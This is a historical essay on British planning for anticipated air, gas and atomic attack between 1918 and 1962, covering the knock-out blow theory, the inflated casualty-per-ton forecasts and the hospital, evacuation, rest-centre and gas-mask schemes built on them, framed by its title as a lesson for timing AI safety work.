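# Early preparation for anticipated weapons, 1918–1962, and the timing of AI safety work

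## Planning for weapons that did not yet work

Between 1918 and the early 1960s, governments and scientists spent heavily on preparing for weapons that did not yet work, or that the expected enemy did not yet have. They expected fleets of bombers able to end a war in weeks, gas attacks on cities, atomic bombs and long-range missiles. Some of these weapons arrived earlier than expected, some arrived later, some took a form that few had planned for, and some never arrived. The preparations also had mixed results, and some were useful even though the forecasts behind them were wrong.

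Governments started early because of lead time, the interval between beginning a preparation and being able to use it. Stanley Baldwin, the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that preparing against air attack took years, so any government that had neglected it would have been guilty of "criminal negligence" (Hansard, 1932). But a government that starts years ahead has to guess what threat it will face.

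### What the First World War had shown

Germany bombed Britain with Zeppelin airships from 1915 and with Gotha aeroplanes from 1917. The damage was small compared with the losses on the Western Front. 1914-1918-Online's *The Zeppelin Menace* puts the campaign's toll at 1,394 dead and 3,349 injured, including 162 killed in a single raid in June 1917. Richard Titmuss, in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the British official history of the Second World War, counts 1,413 dead from about 300 tons of bombs. German aircraft dropped three tons in the worst raid on London.

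The First World War had already produced some evidence of the bomber's limits. British defences shot down enough Gothas in the summer of 1917 to push the Germans into bombing by night. Civilian morale held, and people called for reprisals against German towns, according to 1914-1918-Online's *London, Bombing of*, although war production fell sharply around each attack and the defence of Britain tied down sixteen squadrons. Tami Davis Biddle's *Air Power and Warfare* (2019), a monograph for the US Army War College, finds that the British public of 1917 was indignant, although much of the elite thought it was terrified. Pre-war writers had predicted that urban labourers, women and Jews would crack under bombing, and many observers believed they saw this happen because they expected it.

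The raids also changed how Britain organised its defences. In July 1917 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, brought the South African general Jan Smuts into the War Cabinet and asked him to review air defence and the air services as a whole. Smuts's first report led to the London Air Defence Area, a command to protect the capital, as *The birth of the Royal Air Force* (2018) recounts. His second, in August, led to the creation of the Royal Air Force (RAF) on 1 April 1918.

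That second report, transcribed in IBCC Digital Archive's *Jan Smuts, the formation of the RAF and air policing*, relied heavily on aircraft that did not yet exist. Smuts expected British factories to produce more machines by the summer of 1918 than the army and navy could use, and somebody had to plan for the surplus. He thought that bombing industry and cities might become the main operation of war, and he saw no limit to its future scale. Britain created the world's first independent air force partly to carry out such a campaign, but it never took place. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of Britain's long-range bombing force, received few aircraft in 1918, and the large bomber that Britain was developing to reach Berlin came too late for the war.

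Gas went from failure to mass use much faster. In October 1914 and January 1915 the German army fired shells of chemical irritant, with no useful effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the cloud onto unprepared defenders. Phosgene followed in December and mustard gas in July 1917. Mustard gas burns any exposed skin and can injure people days after an attack. Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, gives 496,000 killed and wounded for France, Germany, Britain and the United States together, and warns that all such figures are unreliable. *Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review, gives a much higher total for the whole war, about 90,000 dead and 1.3 million injured. Nearly all of these people were soldiers, and most of the gas reached them in artillery and mortar rounds. Planners who imagined a gas raid on a city were therefore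 combining two wartime weapons, gas and bomber aircraft.

Neither record by itself suggested that bombing could ruin a capital in a week, but the speed at which aircraft had improved impressed people after 1918. The warplanes of 1914 were flimsy, and four years later there were bombers with four engines. Biddle describes how many observers concluded that aircraft would keep improving at that pace, that attack would outpace defence, and that bombers would carry gas. Many also believed, wrongly, that the German army had never lost in the field and that a weary home population had given up the war, which made civilian will look like the obvious target. Because wartime bombing had been so marginal beside the ground war, its disappointing results settled very little, and enthusiasts could answer that nobody had yet tried it properly.

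In 1922 Lord Balfour, chair of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the British government's main defence planning body, wrote that a continental enemy could drop 75 tons of bombs on London every day for as long as it liked. The Italian officer Giulio Douhet had gone further in *The Command of the Air* (1921), describing whole societies collapsing under explosive, incendiary and gas bombs. The historian Michael Sherry, whom Biddle cites, calls Douhet's method crude extrapolation. Douhet projected the growth of the bomber forward but left out the possibility that aviation might also strengthen the defender.

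### The knock-out blow

These expectations developed into the theory of the knock-out blow, a sudden air attack on cities so heavy that it would defeat a country within days or weeks, before it could mobilise. *The first knock-out blow?* (2006), a post on the historian Brett Holman's research blog, Airminded, dates its earliest example of the phrase in this context to April 1914. That month, Colonel Louis Jackson, a British engineer, asked in a lecture what would happen if aeroplanes started more fires in London than the fire brigade could handle, or if a Zeppelin dropped half a ton of explosive on the Admiralty. Jackson admitted he was reluctant to follow the argument to its end.

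According to *The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2014), several writers turned the idea of a knock-out blow from the air into a strategic theory during and after the First World War, and this theory became a consensus in the 1920s and close to an orthodoxy among both pacifists and militarists by the 1930s. Holman concludes that the knock-out blow was a myth but had real consequences.

The theory appealed to both camps because each could use it to support its own policy. If no defence against bombers is possible, a militarist can conclude that the country needs a bigger bomber force to threaten retaliation, and a pacifist can conclude that arms are futile and only disarmament will do. Both arguments needed the premise, so neither camp had much reason to attack it. Internationalists had their own version of the argument. *World Police for World Peace* (Holman, 2010) links the theory to the wide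 British enthusiasm for an international air force that would keep the peace.

Baldwin gave the premise its best-known form in his speech of 10 November 1932, when he said that "the bomber will always get through" and that the man in the street should realise no power on earth could protect him from bombing. He was speaking in a debate on a Labour disarmament motion, which the House rejected by 402 votes to 44. He was Lord President of the Council at the time and, as Airminded (2007) points out, not prime minister. His influence came from leading the largest party in the coalition government.

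People quote Baldwin's line far more often than his argument, which was about the difficulty of finding bombers. They would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so defenders of one large town would have to watch sectors of tens or hundreds of cubic miles. In cloud and fog, no affordable number of fighters would have much chance of meeting the attackers. Baldwin concluded that the only defence was offence, which meant killing the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. His reasoning was reasonable for 1932, but it depended on the unstated assumption that defenders would go on having to find aircraft by eye and ear.

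The claim also has a weak reading, that some bombers will reach their targets whatever the defender does, and a strong one, that defence is pointless. The weak reading was true then and stayed true, but people switched between the two. When Baldwin proposed to expand the RAF in July 1934, Labour politicians quoted his 1932 sentence against him, and he retreated to the weak reading. Some bombers would get through, he said, but a strong air force could make an attacker wonder whether the raid was worth the cost. Airminded's *It’s that quote again — II* (2019), a search of digitised British newspapers, found surprisingly few quotations of the line in these years. Those it found treat the line as received wisdom, and nobody on either side of the 1934 debate disputed it. In March 1936, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*, a member asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether he still held to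 his view. He replied that "valuable progress" had been made on defence and declined to give details.

### Expected weapons and actual ones

Several forecasts from these decades, including the knock-out blow, were wrong, though not all in the same way.

| Period | Weapon expected | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–18 | A British bomber fleet able to help decide the war | A small bombing force; the war ended before the Berlin bomber was ready |
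| 1922–24 | A continental air force dropping 75 to 100 tons a day on London | No attack in that decade or the next |
| 1937–39 | Up to 3,500 tons of German bombs on the first day of war, then about 700 tons a day for weeks, in the estimates that Titmuss reports | No such attack in 1939; the Blitz, a long night-bombing campaign, from September 1940 to May 1941 |
| 1935–45 | Gas bombs on British cities | None |
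| 1939–45 | A German atomic bomb | No German bomb; two American ones, on Japan, in August 1945 |
| 1944–45 | More raids by manned bombers | V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets as well |
| 1949 | A Soviet atomic bomb, most probably in 1953 | A Soviet test in August 1949 |
| 1950s | Large fleets of Soviet long-range bombers | Far fewer bombers than American forecasts; hydrogen bombs by 1955 and an intercontinental missile test in 1957 |
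| 1957–62 | Hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s | A handful in 1961; shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 |

A forecast of this sort can fail in five ways.

- It can be wrong about the kind of weapon. British plans of the 1930s dealt with aircraft that had crews. Clapson (2019), in *The Blitz Companion*, lists V-1 and V-2 attacks on London in 1944 and 1945, and a V-2 flew too fast for any fighter to catch.
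- It can be wrong about the date. American intelligence had the Soviet bomb about four years too late. British planners had the assault on London a year too early.
- It can be wrong about scale, meaning how many weapons the enemy will have or how much it will deliver. German aircraft dropped roughly 37,000 tonnes of bombs on Britain in the whole of 1940. At the forecast 700 tons a day they would have got through that in under eight weeks.
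- It can be wrong about the effect of each unit, such as the number of people that a ton of bombs will kill or injure. British planners set this figure much too high before 1939. The hydrogen bomb produced the opposite error, since defences that might have been tolerable against atomic bombs let through far too much once each bomb could destroy a whole city.
- It can be wrong about whether anyone uses the weapon. Britain and Germany both held stocks of gas throughout the Second World War, and neither dropped it on the other's cities.

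Errors in the expected number of weapons and in the harm each one does multiply, because total damage is roughly the product of the two. A planner who overestimates both by a factor of three overestimates the damage by a factor of nine, even though neither assumption is absurd. Errors in the expected date have a different effect. If a weapon arrives late, the preparations sit idle for a while and may age, and if it arrives early, they are unfinished.

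### How to judge a preparation

A preparation succeeded if, given what actually happened, it left people better off than the likely alternative use of the same money and people would have. It failed if it turned out to be useless or harmful. Whether the weapon arrived is too crude a test. The comparison with the alternative matters because almost any large effort does some good to somebody. A shelter that saves ten lives may still be a poor use of concrete if the same concrete could have built something more useful. This comparison is also the weakest part of any verdict, because governments seldom record what they would otherwise have done with the money, and historians have to estimate it from the choices that were open at the time.

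A preparation can be reasonable even if it turns out not to be needed. A householder who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has not made a mistake. Planners' decisions should be judged by what they could have known at the time. That can differ from one part of a forecast to another, as it did in the interwar theory of bombing. Nobody in 1924 could have known how many aircraft Germany would build in the late 1930s, and Baldwin in 1932 had no good reason to expect a new way of finding aircraft in cloud. The forecast of mass panic was harder to justify. Londoners had endured the raids of 1917 and 1918 without breaking, and officials could have consulted that evidence, although it came from light raids and left room for doubt about heavy ones.

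Preparations also differ in how much they depend on a single forecast. A gas mask is a specific preparation, useful only if an enemy uses gas of roughly the expected sort. An ambulance service is general capacity. Its crews can carry the wounded whether gas, high explosive or a collapsing building has hurt them, and they would have work to do even if no war came. Most preparations lie somewhere between the two. The air defence organisation that Britain had built by 1918 was of no use against submarines, but it served as the basis for the one that met a new generation of German bombers in 1940. General capacity can also be less effective against a particular weapon. If gas does come, ambulances can carry the casualties but can't prevent them as masks could.

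## British casualty forecasts and the emergency services built on them

British planners estimated casualties in a future air war by multiplying the tons of bombs an enemy might drop by the number of casualties each ton would cause. The Air Staff, the officers who planned for the RAF within the Air Ministry, supplied the tonnage and, at first, the casualty rate. Civil departments used the result to work out how many hospital beds, coffins and policemen the country would need. This work was called air raid precautions (ARP). A subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence coordinated it from 1924, and a Home Office department ran it from 1935.

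### Fifty casualties a ton

The forecasts took their casualty rate from the German raids of the First World War. The 300 tons of bombs dropped on the whole country had caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 a ton. For London, which was more crowded, *The Expected Attack* gives 52 a ton for the sixteen night raids by aeroplanes in 1917–18 and 121 a ton for the two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on 50 a ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

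The figure of 52 casualties a ton was unreliable. It came from dividing 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs, and Titmuss lists its faults in a long footnote to his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. The official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5, which lowers the rate to about 45. The casualties also include 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for an East End shelter. Excluding them leaves 930 casualties, or about 38 a ton at the revised tonnage. Two raids caused over 40 per cent of the total, and 123 of the casualties came from one disaster at a printing works. Only a quarter of the casualties had died, not a third.

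A constant casualty rate also doesn't account for the shrinking population of a bombed city. People leave, die or go to hospitals elsewhere, so each later ton of bombs falls among fewer people. Fifty casualties per ton might have been reasonable for the first night of a war, but planners also applied it to the sixtieth.

At the end of 1938 the Home Office's ARP Department replaced the estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs with 72. According to reports from the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona that March had caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. The department arbitrarily divided the other 2,000 equally between badly and slightly injured, which gave 24 killed, 24 badly injured and 24 slightly injured per ton. About six months later it received figures for nearly the whole war in Barcelona, during which 730 tons of bombs had caused 17.2 casualties per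 ton, very close to the rate British cities would later experience. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who was planning on 72 received the new figure.

### Rising tonnage, and the sum behind 600,000 dead

While the casualty rate stayed put for fourteen years, the tonnage climbed. The right-hand column below multiplies each estimate by 50.

| Year of estimate | Expected bombs | Casualties a day at 50 a ton |
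|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London, indefinitely | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first | 32,200, with perhaps 175,000 on the first |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight | 35,000 |

The Air Staff derived the 644 tons from an expected German force of 1,710 bombers in April 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for attacks on France, then more than half of the remainder for British defences, counter-attacks, bad weather and accidents. They set the first day's figure at 3,500 tons to allow for a supposed German love of the colossal, although this was about one and a half times the daily capacity they had given the entire force.

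The best-known casualty figure comes from a Committee of Imperial Defence paper on compensation, written the same year. It assumed that sixty days of attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties a ton, that would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, which is close to the Air Staff's estimate of 644. One third of the casualties were deaths, the same share assumed in 1924. *References to Unpublished Sources*, the list of archive papers behind the official history, dates the tonnage estimate to January 1937 and the casualty paper to June. Nobody had studied what sixty days of heavy bombing would do to a city, and the forecast in effect scaled up sixteen night raids by a factor of about 1,700.

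By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, but they kept applying it to each new estimate of bomb tonnage. It was easy to remember, and the Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's views on bombing. No one had run the experiments that might have produced a better number, mainly because the government would not pay for research on high explosive.

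In 1938, officials in the ministry's new hospital division finally began to doubt the forecasts. According to Titmuss's *Preparations*, they asked whether a country with losses on this scale could carry on a war at all. But they did not tell other departments about their doubts and did not feel competent to dispute the forecasts with the Air Ministry. When they asked the Minister for the Coordination of Defence for advice, he repeated the Air Ministry's latest figures and added that the Home Office was now using 72.

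### What departments planned on these numbers

The Ministry of Health's sums came to between 1.0 and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long each patient stayed. The Home Office worked out that it would need 20 million square feet of coffin timber a month, and so it contemplated mass graves and burning bodies in lime. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. (The same forecasts weighed on diplomacy and on air policy, and gas masks formed a large programme of their own.)

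Officials also expected panic, though they had weaker evidence for it. In the winter of 1917–18, more than 100,000 Londoners a night, and once as many as 300,000, sheltered in the Underground. In 1924 the first ARP committee took this as a sign that bombing would damage morale far more than it would injure people. *Air raid casualties in the first world war* (2015) describes the same behaviour as a precaution by people who lived in dangerous districts or in houses that gave little protection, which seems at least as plausible.

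Fear of mass panic shaped successive plans. In 1931 the first evacuation committee saw its task as preventing a disorderly flight from London, and suggested a police cordon round the city. In 1937 and 1938 the Commissioner of Police wanted some 17,000 regular troops, on top of 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and prevent panic at the stations. A committee of eminent London psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On official casualty estimates, that meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The committee asked for clinics open around the clock, special hospitals and mobile teams. But the only direct evidence came from a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, who told the ministry in May 1939 that the civil war had brought no marked rise in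 acute neuroses.

### The casualties that came

Titmuss compares the forecasts with the actual casualties in *Arithmetic of Stress*. Over the whole war, German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. London had 55 per cent of the killed and seriously injured, according to The Psychologist. In the worst month, a little over 16,000 people were killed or seriously wounded, according to Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), compared with about 600 in the worst month of the First World War. The 1937 forecast had implied 30,000 casualties a day, including slight injuries.

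The forecast overestimated both the pace of the bombing and the casualties per ton. German aircraft dropped about 57,000 tons on the United Kingdom by December 1941, more than the 36,000 in the 1937 calculation, but they took over two years to do it instead of two months. For a hospital service, the pace matters more than the total because beds can be reused. Each ton also hurt far fewer people than expected. In night raids on large cities, a ton killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly, so the actual rate was 15 to 20 casualties per ton, where planners had assumed 50 and then 72.

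There were far fewer mental casualties than predicted. *Argument of Strain*, another of Titmuss's chapters, reports that fewer people attended hospitals and clinics with neurotic illnesses, and that suicides fell. Government researchers studied absence from work after raids, reasoning that a population in collapse would stay away. They found that damage to people's houses explained the absences. Workers whose homes were uninhabitable missed about six days, which *Argument of Strain* describes as a fair amount of time to find another home.

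Later historians have questioned how much these records show. Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence of a rise in admissions for mental illness, but they leave open whether strain showed up as stomach complaints and other bodily disorders, and note that civilians had little to gain by going into hospital. Croft (2016) found that doctors at the time disagreed about how much civilian neurosis there was, and argues that official policy helped create the story of a war with few psychological casualties. The forecast of mass panic was plainly wrong, but it is much less certain how much quieter distress went unrecorded.

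### The hospital scheme

The Emergency Medical Service began as a scheme to collect huge numbers of wounded people, operate on them and bury those who died. When the Ministry of Health took charge in June 1938, it knew little about Britain's two separate hospital systems. Charities ran the voluntary hospitals, and local authorities ran the municipal ones, many of which had started as workhouses.

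The forecast of 72 casualties per ton of bombs meant the country would need 430,000 hospital beds by the fourth week of war, but England and Wales had only about 80,000 suitable for long treatment. The Cabinet therefore gave up on meeting the forecast and in April 1939 set a target of 300,000 beds, the most it thought the country could manage. Any forecast above that level would have produced the same target. The high forecast did have a political effect. For three years the Treasury, the local authorities and two rival departments had argued over who should pay for and control which hospitals. Titmuss thinks that only alarming estimates and the nearness of war overcame their resistance to a single national scheme.

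That scheme made lasting additions to Britain's hospitals. The ministry surveyed them and found that even famous city hospitals were mostly antiquated or structurally unsafe. By October 1939 it had installed nearly 1,000 new operating theatres, and it later built hutted wards, laboratories, a blood transfusion service and special centres for fractures, burns and head injuries. Few of the early patients were the casualties it had planned for. In the scheme's first eight months, its hospitals admitted some 82,000 sick soldiers and only 1,340 civilians, most of them evacuated children, according to *Hospitals in Transition*.

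These preparations harmed civilians who were already sick. At the outbreak of war, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients in roughly two days, some 40,000 more than the ministry had intended. They included people with untreated cancer and 7,000 to 8,000 with tuberculosis, some of whom went back to crowded homes with young children. Hospitals treated far fewer air raid casualties in the entire war than the number of patients they had sent home. Meanwhile, the government was paying £100,000 a week to keep beds empty. The ministry eased the restrictions over the winter, but *Hospitals for the Sick* shows that the old and the chronically ill remained the lowest priority until 1945.

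The service was probably still worthwhile, because theatres, ambulances and surgeons were useful to soldiers and bombed civilians whatever tonnage of bombs fell. The mass discharge of patients in September 1939 turned out to be a mistake, because it made sense only if the knock-out blow came that week. The neurosis centres, which the ministry had set up before those for burns and fractures, also turned out to be a mistake.

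The effect on later policy is harder to measure. In 1941 the government promised a comprehensive hospital service after the war and ordered new surveys to prepare for it. Titmuss holds that the war that planners expected shaped the hospital services of 1945 at least as much as the actual war did. The Socialist Health Association's *Health for All Chapter 3*, a wartime critique, says the inflated casualty figures led to a scheme that preserved the two types of hospital and didn't try to unite all medical services. Both can be right, since the scheme linked the hospitals without changing who owned them. It is unknown whether peacetime politics would have produced the same reform a few years later.

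### Evacuation and regional government

Evacuation had started as a form of crowd control, but it proved useful because bombs caused fewer casualties in less densely populated areas. In the London region, each ton of bombs caused about 3 casualties where fewer than five people lived on an acre and about 20 where more than forty did. Moving a family even a few miles out of the centre therefore made it much safer.

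The government moved people in September 1939, but the bombing began a year later, and many had come home by then. Planners had prepared to control a panicked flight, but officials instead had to persuade people to leave. Only 45 per cent of the expected numbers left under the official scheme in the first exodus, according to *The War and the People* (Wootton 1950), a review of Titmuss's book. About half a million fewer people left Greater London during the nine months of bombing than around the outbreak of war.

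Titmuss defends the scheme as a safety valve, because it stayed voluntary and parents who kept their children at home knew they could change their minds. This is plausible, though nobody can test it against a London without evacuation. The scheme also had the unintended effect of helping to widen the welfare services, because reports on the condition of evacuated children shocked the public. The military crisis of 1940 contributed too. *Unfinished Business* records a rise in school dinners in England and Wales from 130,000 a day in July 1940 to 1,650,000 in February 1945.

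The government also appointed regional commissioners, each with a small staff drawn from the home departments, to take complete control of a region if bombing cut it off from London. This never happened, but the regional structure was still of some use for ordinary administration. It was a sensible piece of general capacity, but the government had only half built it. In May 1940 the Ministry of Health handed many hospital decisions to its regional offices and linked them with the commissioners' staffs. In London, where 96 separate authorities dealt with billeting and housing, the ministry's regional office was supposed to coordinate them, but in September 1940 it was short of staff and its powers were unclear.

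### The people without homes

Hardly anybody had planned for homelessness, the largest social problem of the bombing. On average a ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed ten houses, made another twenty-five temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged eighty. For every civilian killed, thirty-five were bombed out of their homes. By June 1941 about 2,250,000 people had been homeless at some point.

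The government had the information to foresee this. In 1938 a committee on war damage had estimated that bombing might destroy 500,000 houses in the first year. At three and a half people to a house, the ratio in Titmuss's London figures, that would leave 1.75 million people homeless. Yet the officials responsible for relief assumed that the bombed-out would go home or find somewhere else after a few hours, leaving only a few to billet. Wootton points out that the government thought damage to property would be too great to insure, yet also thought that people with minor injuries would have homes to return to. Different committees had worked on the two questions. Officials had probably also focused on the people they expected to be killed or become hysterical, and so paid less attention to the much larger number who would be alive and calm but homeless.

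The poor law authorities, the local bodies that looked after the destitute, were to provide rest centres where homeless people could get food and shelter for a few hours. In September 1939 many of these centres existed only on paper, and a year later most places had made little progress. *The Challenge of London's Homeless* attributes this mainly to the financial rules. Each authority had to pay for its own residents while the state paid for people from elsewhere, which would have meant sorting bombed families into the two groups and dividing costs such as latrines between them. The Treasury refused for months to lend blankets. Because no bombs fell in the first winter, the government sold 100,000 blankets to the French Army and persuaded manufacturers to cancel contracts for over 400,000 camp beds.

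The heavy raids on London began on 7 September 1940. Within nineteen days 25,000 people were living in the region's rest centres, about a third of them because of unexploded bombs, real or suspected. In one Stepney school 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories. Voluntary societies and neighbours kept many centres running. In Islington a beetroot seller walked into a rest centre, took charge, and settled up to 300 people each night.

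The government then repaired the service quickly. Within days the Minister of Health gave the London County Council a free hand to spend, and at the end of November the Treasury agreed to bear the whole cost across the country. By the spring of 1941, though the raids were heavier, the region's centres never held more than 12,000 people at once. This recovery shows that rest centres could be set up quickly, so a government could leave them until late if it had blankets, beds and money ready to release. Britain had spent the quiet year running those stocks down. The rest centres prepared before the raids failed, and the service that succeeded was largely a new one built under attack.

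### Did the precautions keep the toll down?

Shelters and evacuation saved lives, and Titmuss lists the government's protective measures among the reasons casualties were lower than forecast. One could therefore defend the forecasters by arguing that casualties were low because Britain had prepared. Surveys from the time allow a rough test of how much of the difference these measures explain.

In several south London boroughs in December 1940, only about half the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that, if all of them had, deaths and serious injuries from one common size of bomb would have fallen by half. If both figures are right, a person in a shelter ran about a third of the risk of a person outside one. In November 1940, about 40 per cent of Londoners slept in shelters. At that ratio, if they had all stayed in their beds, casualties would have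 been about a third higher, at 20 to 27 a ton instead of the actual 15 to 20.

The rate can also be adjusted for evacuation, using a generous estimate of how many people were away. Greater London's civilian population fell by about 17 per cent around the outbreak of war and by another 12 per cent between June 1940 and June 1941. If nobody had returned in between, a little over a quarter of the population would have been away. Counting them all as present during the bombing brings the rate to between 28 and 37.

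That is still well short of 50, and at best about half of 72. It is close to 38, the rate for the 1917–18 raids after excluding casualties from shell splinters and the crush and correcting the tonnage. Precautions may therefore account for much of the difference between the two wars, but they don't justify the multiplier. They also don't explain the gap between forecast and actual tonnage, because shelters didn't reduce the number of bombs that German aircraft dropped.

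The precautions also killed some people. Accidental deaths among the elderly began to rise in 1939, before any serious bombing, and Titmuss suspects the blackout was a cause. Falls killed over 2,300 more people above 65 in 1939–41 than they would have at peacetime rates. About 130 children drowned in water tanks that the authorities had put on bombed sites and elsewhere for fighting fires. The shelters probably saved far more lives than were lost in these ways.

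## Gas masks for British civilians

The gas mask was the most specific of Britain's civil defence preparations and reached more people than any other. The government had given away about 50 million by the outbreak of war, but no British civilian ever needed one in an enemy gas attack. Some of the women who made the masks died as a result of the work.

### From research to a free mask

British research on gas continued after the First World War. In May 1920 the Cabinet accepted a committee's view that a country unprepared for gas warfare risked sudden disaster, and that scientists could not study defence without also studying attack. The work centred on Porton Down, a military research station in Wiltshire. Schmidt (2017), in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, counts 23 scientific staff there in 1922 and 120 in 1936–37. Between 1930 and 1935 the Chemical Defence Research Department tested Belgian,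 Italian, Russian and French respirators for civilian and military use, according to *Development of civilian gas masks*, a National Archives catalogue entry for photographs of the trials.

At the start of the 1930s the government had not decided whether to give masks to the whole population. Grayzel (2022) describes in *Defending Civilians* how the issue became public. In 1935 officials published their first civil defence measures and admitted that they could not guarantee anyone's safety. Feminists, socialists, scientists and Quakers objected. The public argument changed after Italy used gas in Ethiopia.

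On 8 April 1936 Geoffrey Lloyd, a junior Home Office minister, promised free masks for everyone in areas exposed to air attack. He said that during a raid people should stay indoors in a room they had sealed against gas, and that the mask was mainly to help those caught outside, or whose sealed room had been damaged, reach a safe place (Hansard, 1936).

A mask for short journeys could cost two shillings, or a tenth of a pound, according to a November 1936 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The report repeats a claim that the mask would resist the strongest concentration of gas for fifteen minutes and normal gas conditions for four or five hours. At that price, 40 million masks would cost about £4 million, about as much as the government later spent in forty weeks on keeping hospital beds empty.

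Private firms made the parts, and factories under Home Office supervision assembled the containers. The factory in Blackburn, Lancashire, opened at the beginning of 1937 and was planned to make half a million masks a week. Production seems to have kept to the plan. Sir Samuel Hoare, Home Secretary during the Munich crisis, told the Commons that his department had built up 40 million masks in 80 weeks, an average of half a million a week, according to Hansard's *air raid defence*. *The Expected Attack* gives 19.5 million containers by the end of 1937, which roughly fits that rate.

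### Fitting the population in September 1938

The Home Office stored the masks unassembled in its own depots. In April 1938 it asked local authorities to take delivery and to find out which sizes their residents needed. Hardly any did. It asked again in July, with little more success. When Germany's demands on Czechoslovakia brought Europe close to war that September, a large share of the masks was still in the depots, and nobody knew which sizes most towns needed.

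On 24 September the Home Office told local authorities to start handing out masks. On what became known as "Gas Mask Sunday", people across the country queued to be fitted (Grayzel, 2022, *Unveiling the Gas Mask*). The Home Office had to guess the proportion of each size from a census in two local authorities and fittings on selected staff. As a result, Liverpool had 127,320 too many large masks and 37,321 too many medium ones, but 84,093 too few small ones (Hansard, 1938). Coventry, which had sent in its figures, reported receiving everything it needed.

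Published gas mask totals for the crisis range from 30 to 40 million, mostly because they count different things. Lloyd said in Hansard (1938) that factories had made about 40 million by 5 October, and admitted that this was not enough for everyone. Hoare said in November that the Home Office had distributed over 38 million within a few days, but he had said 30 million earlier in the same speech and didn't explain the difference. Fridlund's *Keep Calm and Carry One* reports that 35 million boxed masks had been issued by the time the crisis ended. Hoare's higher figure may include masks that had reached town halls but not yet households, although this is a guess.

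Local authorities had received over 46 million gas masks by the end of May 1939, according to Hansard (1939), and Fridlund puts the number at some 50 million by the outbreak of war. In late September 1939, more than three weeks into the war, an MP was still complaining about the lack of masks for babies and young children (Hansard, 1939).

### What the mask could stop

The mask had a thin rubber facepiece with a transparent window, and a metal container with two filters: a fibrous pad that caught fine particles, and charcoal that took up the gas. The wearer breathed in through the container. When the wearer breathed out, a rubber disc closed the container, and the air escaped by lifting the edges of the facepiece off the skin. The mask therefore needed no separate outlet valve, according to *WW2 ARP & Civil Defence Respirators (Gas Masks)*, a collectors' page from WW2 Civil Defence. The design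 depended on a close fit, so the shortage of small sizes mattered. A baby's helmet enclosed its head and body, and an adult pumped in filtered air.

After the Munich crisis the Home Office assured every household that the filters could absorb any gas "known to be capable of being used in war". This was probably fair for the lung gases of 1918 at the concentrations likely in a town. Ministers said less about extreme concentrations. In March 1937 an MP asked how long the mask would hold out against 10 grams of phosgene per cubic metre of air. Lloyd declined to give a time, saying that such a concentration would be very hard to maintain and that an answer would mislead. He did say that the mask would keep out mustard gas vapour for very long periods (Hansard, 1937).

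But mustard gas also burns the skin, and the mask covered only the face. Soldiers in the First World War had worn treated leather gloves and suits soaked in linseed oil, which nobody could keep on for long. Civilians had only the sealed room to protect their skin. If German aircraft had sprayed a city with mustard gas, it would have injured many people even though their masks worked.

British planners did not know that nerve agents existed. Germany was developing these compounds, which disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and can enter through the skin as well as the lungs. According to Schmidt, Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about them even in the spring of 1945. Charcoal would probably have held back some of the vapour, but Britain could not test its masks against unknown agents.

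The government did adapt the stockpile to one further threat, arsenical smokes, which are clouds of fine irritant particles that charcoal stops poorly. In the same exchange of March 1937, the MP asked how much harder a dense arsenical smoke would make it to breathe through the filter. Lloyd dismissed the question as having "no practical significance". The Manawatu Standard (1940), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that by June 1940 factories had been making an additional filter against smokes on a large scale for weeks, and that officials denied any connection with the war situation. The Gas Mask and Respirator Wiki, a hobbyists' site, identifies it as the Contex filter and dates it to May 1940.

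The new filter went on the end of the existing container, so the government could improve tens of millions of masks without replacing them. The upgrade doesn't prove Lloyd wrong, since he had answered a question about one extreme concentration. It was possible because smokes, like the older gases, harm people who inhale them, but no extra filter would have protected skin from mustard gas.

### High explosive and fire

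Britain's early civil defence focused more on gas than on high explosive or incendiary bombs. *The Expected Attack* notes that five of the eight handbooks and memoranda the ARP Department issued in 1935 and 1936 dealt with gas. This was mainly because government chemists had studied gas for years, while research on the other two weapons went unfunded. Winston Churchill, then a backbencher, had warned the Commons in November 1934 that incendiaries were the most dangerous form of air attack. The Home Office set up committees on structural protection and on fire in 1935 and 1936.

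The Munich crisis exposed the imbalance between gas masks and other civil defence preparations. Herbert Morrison, leader of the London County Council, said that London needed about 3,000 auxiliary fire appliances and had 99 on 27 September 1938. Hoare replied that the council had for a time refused the lighter machines and had still not submitted its fire scheme. Trenches dug that month provided shelter for about a million people nationwide, according to the same Hansard debate, while 38 million masks were distributed.

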